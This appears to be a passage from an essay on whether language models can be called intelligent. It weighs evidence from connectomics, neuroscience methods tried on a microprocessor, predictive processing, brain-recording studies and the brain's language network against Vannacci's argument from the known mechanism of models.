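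It is easy to read too much into public demonstrations for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a 2026 map of more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's nervous system, and how programmers quickly used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber player, for example, said it was overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

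Human brains are much further from this stage. The largest piece imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have identified some 16,000 cells in it and fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, consider such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding nervous systems, and say that even the simple brains of laboratory animals "remain a black box".

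### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Better data about the brain may not be enough to explain how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the type used in early Apple and Atari machines. A simulation provided the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which act as switches, at every moment while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

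They first copied studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they contribute to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the game happens to need. A researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

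Other methods produced similar results. A few transistors switched in step with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen but had no direct part in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. One technique, which condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording still learned little about how the chip processes information.

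"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", which tested neuroscience methods on a chip running video games, warns against generalising too freely from its results because brains differ from chips in many ways. It also notes that the games use many functions at once, and that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Even so, the paper finds little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains. The methods missed the middle level of description, which for a chip includes registers and adders. Any account of human reasoning would also have to work at this middle level.

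### Whether brains are predictors too

A popular reply to "it only predicts the next token" is that brains only predict as well. Astral Codex Ten argues that on any level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data. This draws on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. A basic version of the correction is:

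new estimate = old estimate + k × (sensed value − predicted value)

Suppose you pick up a milk carton that you expect to weigh 1,000 grams, but your arm senses only 400. The best estimate moves from 1,000 toward 400 by a fraction k of the difference, and k depends on how reliable each source is. If your expectations are typically off by 300 grams and your arm by 100, the best k is 300² / (300² + 100²), or 0.9, and your estimate drops to 460 grams. In the full theories, corrections like this happen at many levels at once. Higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors. The brain learns because these errors also change the connections between neurons.

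The way a brain learns from prediction errors resembles pretraining, in which errors change the weights. But a brain keeps learning from its errors throughout life, while a deployed chatbot's weights stay fixed. A brain also predicts the results of its own movements and can test those predictions by moving. Few neuroscientists doubt that brains make predictions, but they disagree about whether prediction is the brain's main principle or one of many things it does.

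If the theory is right, a system built on prediction can be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that predicting text is enough. GPT-Neo-125M predicted web pages better than people did and was far less intelligent, so intelligence depends heavily on what a system learns in order to predict.

Tremblay (2026) similarly argues in *Shared Minds* that critics who call models stochastic parrots idealise people. In Tremblay's view, people seldom reason through deep symbolic understanding and mostly rely on probabilities and rules of thumb. That is a fair warning against holding models to a standard people don't meet. But calling human thought probabilistic mainly describes which conclusions people tend to reach. A brain and a language model could both fit that description and reach the same conclusions by unrelated steps.

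### Matching models to brain recordings

Researchers have looked for a closer connection between brains and language models by recording brain activity while people read or listen to a text, then running a model on the same text. They fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's activations and test it on sentences they held back.

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with people's brain responses to sentences. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation (the part that isn't noise). Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, but models that scored higher on other language tasks did not. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) studied nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains and listened to a 30-minute podcast. The recordings contained information about the next word before the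 speaker began to say it. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. Adding information about words further ahead to a model's activations improved the match with the scans, which suggests that brains predict over several distances at once.

A language model's activations can predict brain activity without the model and the brain sharing a mechanism. Ice-cream sales can predict thermometer readings because both depend on the weather, and a brain and a model processing the same sentence both depend on its words. Antonello and Huth argue that language models fit brain data because they learn features of language that are useful for many purposes. They found that the activations that best predicted future words weren't the ones that best matched the brain.

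Some of the high scores also came from how researchers tested the formulas. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data behind the 2021 result. Brain scans change slowly, so scans taken close together look alike. If neighbouring scans are split between the data used to fit a formula and the data used to test it, the formula can score well by using what was recorded a moment earlier. With the data split this way, a crude measure of closeness in time scored higher than the language models. With a stricter split, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of what the models had explained in the main dataset. A small part depended on context and sentence structure, so some resemblance remained.

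AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas grew mainly while they were learning grammar, then levelled off even though their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

One likely reason is that people do most of their reasoning outside those areas. In a 2024 essay in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed evidence that the brain has a network specialised for language, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. This network is active when people read, listen or speak, but responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or consider what someone else is thinking.

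Brain damage provides stronger evidence, because it shows what people can do without these areas. In 2005, Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language. The men couldn't reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences such as "The man killed the lion", where swapping the nouns reverses the meaning. They could still solve problems with brackets, and subtraction problems in which swapping the numbers changes the answer.

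This evidence undermines the idea that whatever masters language must be able to reason. A sceptic can go further and argue that a model trained on text has acquired only the counterpart of the language network, and so can speak fluently without thinking. But the evidence is about how human brains divide up the work, and an artificial network needn't divide it the same way. Training could also teach a model more than language, because text contains the results of people's reasoning and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than fluent ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned to count characters, which isn't a language skill, because counting helped it predict line breaks.

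In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared reasoning models with people on seven kinds of task and found that the models generally wrote longer chains of thought on problems that took people longer. This is weak evidence that the models and people use the same method, because almost any method takes more steps for a long sum than for a short one.

### Vannacci's argument from the known mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, turns our ignorance of the brain into an argument against machine intelligence. The letter, which appeared in *Nature*, answers Chen and colleagues, who want us to judge people and models alike by their behaviour. Vannacci objects that this treats both as black boxes when only the human mind is one. The argument runs:

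1. Nobody has another explanation of people's cognitive behaviour, so we are right to explain it by intelligence.
2. Engineers built language models and know how they work, namely by statistical optimisation of token prediction.
3. This mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without any mention of understanding or intelligence.
4. So we have no grounds for calling them intelligent, unless evidence shows that their known mechanism can't fully account for their behaviour.

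Vannacci doesn't say that artificial general intelligence is impossible. In a longer version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci grants that reconstructing how a model reached a particular output is often hard, but holds that a system whose architecture and objective we know is complex, not mysterious.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) defend the second step at length in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They say engineers know a network's structure, its purpose and the function they want it to approximate, because they chose all of these. They add that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict, so surprises don't show that experts fail to understand it. kripken (2026) contrasts this view with that of the many scientists who think our understanding of language models is very limited. One of them, Leon Bergen,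 who helped write the commentary that Vannacci criticises, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Researchers can read and change every number in a language model, so Guest and colleagues are right that "black box" is a poor name for it. But a network may not learn the function its engineers want it to approximate, and knowing the objective doesn't reveal the steps. Anthropic's researchers, for example, guessed wrong about how their own company's model writes rhymes. Nobody designed Claude's character counter, whereas the engineers behind the Atari chip could name every adder because they had put it there.

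Vannacci's third step depends on knowing how the trained model works, because "it optimises token prediction" is true whether the model's answer is right or wrong. To explain a right answer, we would have to describe what the model does with the problem, and what it does might turn out to be reasoning.

Explaining how an ability works is no reason to deny that an animal has it. Shiu and colleagues have traced much of the neural path by which sugar makes a fly extend its feeding tube, and nobody concludes that flies can't taste sugar. The first step implies that human intelligence is different. If we may call people intelligent because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, then a complete neuroscience would take away our grounds for doing so.

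Vannacci has a possible answer, because Vannacci also writes that we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case. On that view, explaining the brain would show what intelligence consists of and wouldn't replace it. That seems right, but it implies that knowing a system's mechanism doesn't count against its intelligence. It matters whether the mechanism is of a suitable kind, and engineers' knowledge of it doesn't settle that.

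The evidence Vannacci asks for in the fourth step is also impossible to provide for any ordinary computer program, because the program and its inputs always account for what it does. If two machines were identical but the builders of one had lost all their records, only that machine could qualify as intelligent by this standard, and it would stop qualifying if someone found the records.

A more modest version of the argument, close to Maudlin's point about imitation apples, still holds. We should ask for more evidence from a model than from a person. How much more depends on the task, because imitation is a much better explanation for a familiar opinion than for the solution to a new problem.

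### How far ignorance can take either side

Our ignorance of the brain makes it hard to claim confidently either that language models are intelligent or that they aren't. Someone who says a model can't be intelligent because people don't think that way has to know how people think, and also that intelligence requires thinking as people do. Someone who says a model is intelligent because it does just what people do also has to know how people think. For all we know, prediction is enough for intelligence, but it is also possible that it isn't.

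Hussain and colleagues recommend making modest claims about human cognition and holding people and machines to the same standards. They note, for instance, that critics who dismiss a model's answers as memorised seldom acknowledge how often people rely on memory in tasks that are supposed to require reasoning.

Some claims about sufficiency can be settled without understanding the brain, however. People knew that adding column by column and carrying the 1 was sufficient for getting sums right long before they knew about neurons. Similarly, anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition can test whether a mechanism is sufficient for intelligence by measuring what it achieves. Our limited understanding of the brain matters for definitions that require a certain kind of internal process, because human thought is the main example of that process and nobody can yet describe it in detail.

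Partial knowledge can still change the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times more likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives even odds that a model works out geometry problems rather than recalling similar ones. The model then solves problems of an unfamiliar type, which they judge four times as likely if it works problems out as if it recalls similar ones. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the model then fails on a question that contains an irrelevant sentence, which they judge only a third as likely if it works problems out. The odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%.

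These numbers are invented, and people with different theories of reasoning would choose others, but they could still agree on whether each finding is evidence for or against reasoning. Discoveries about the brain would also count. If neuroscientists found that people solve geometry problems by the same internal steps as a model, that would be strong evidence that the model reasons. Finding different steps would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because there may be more than one way to reason.
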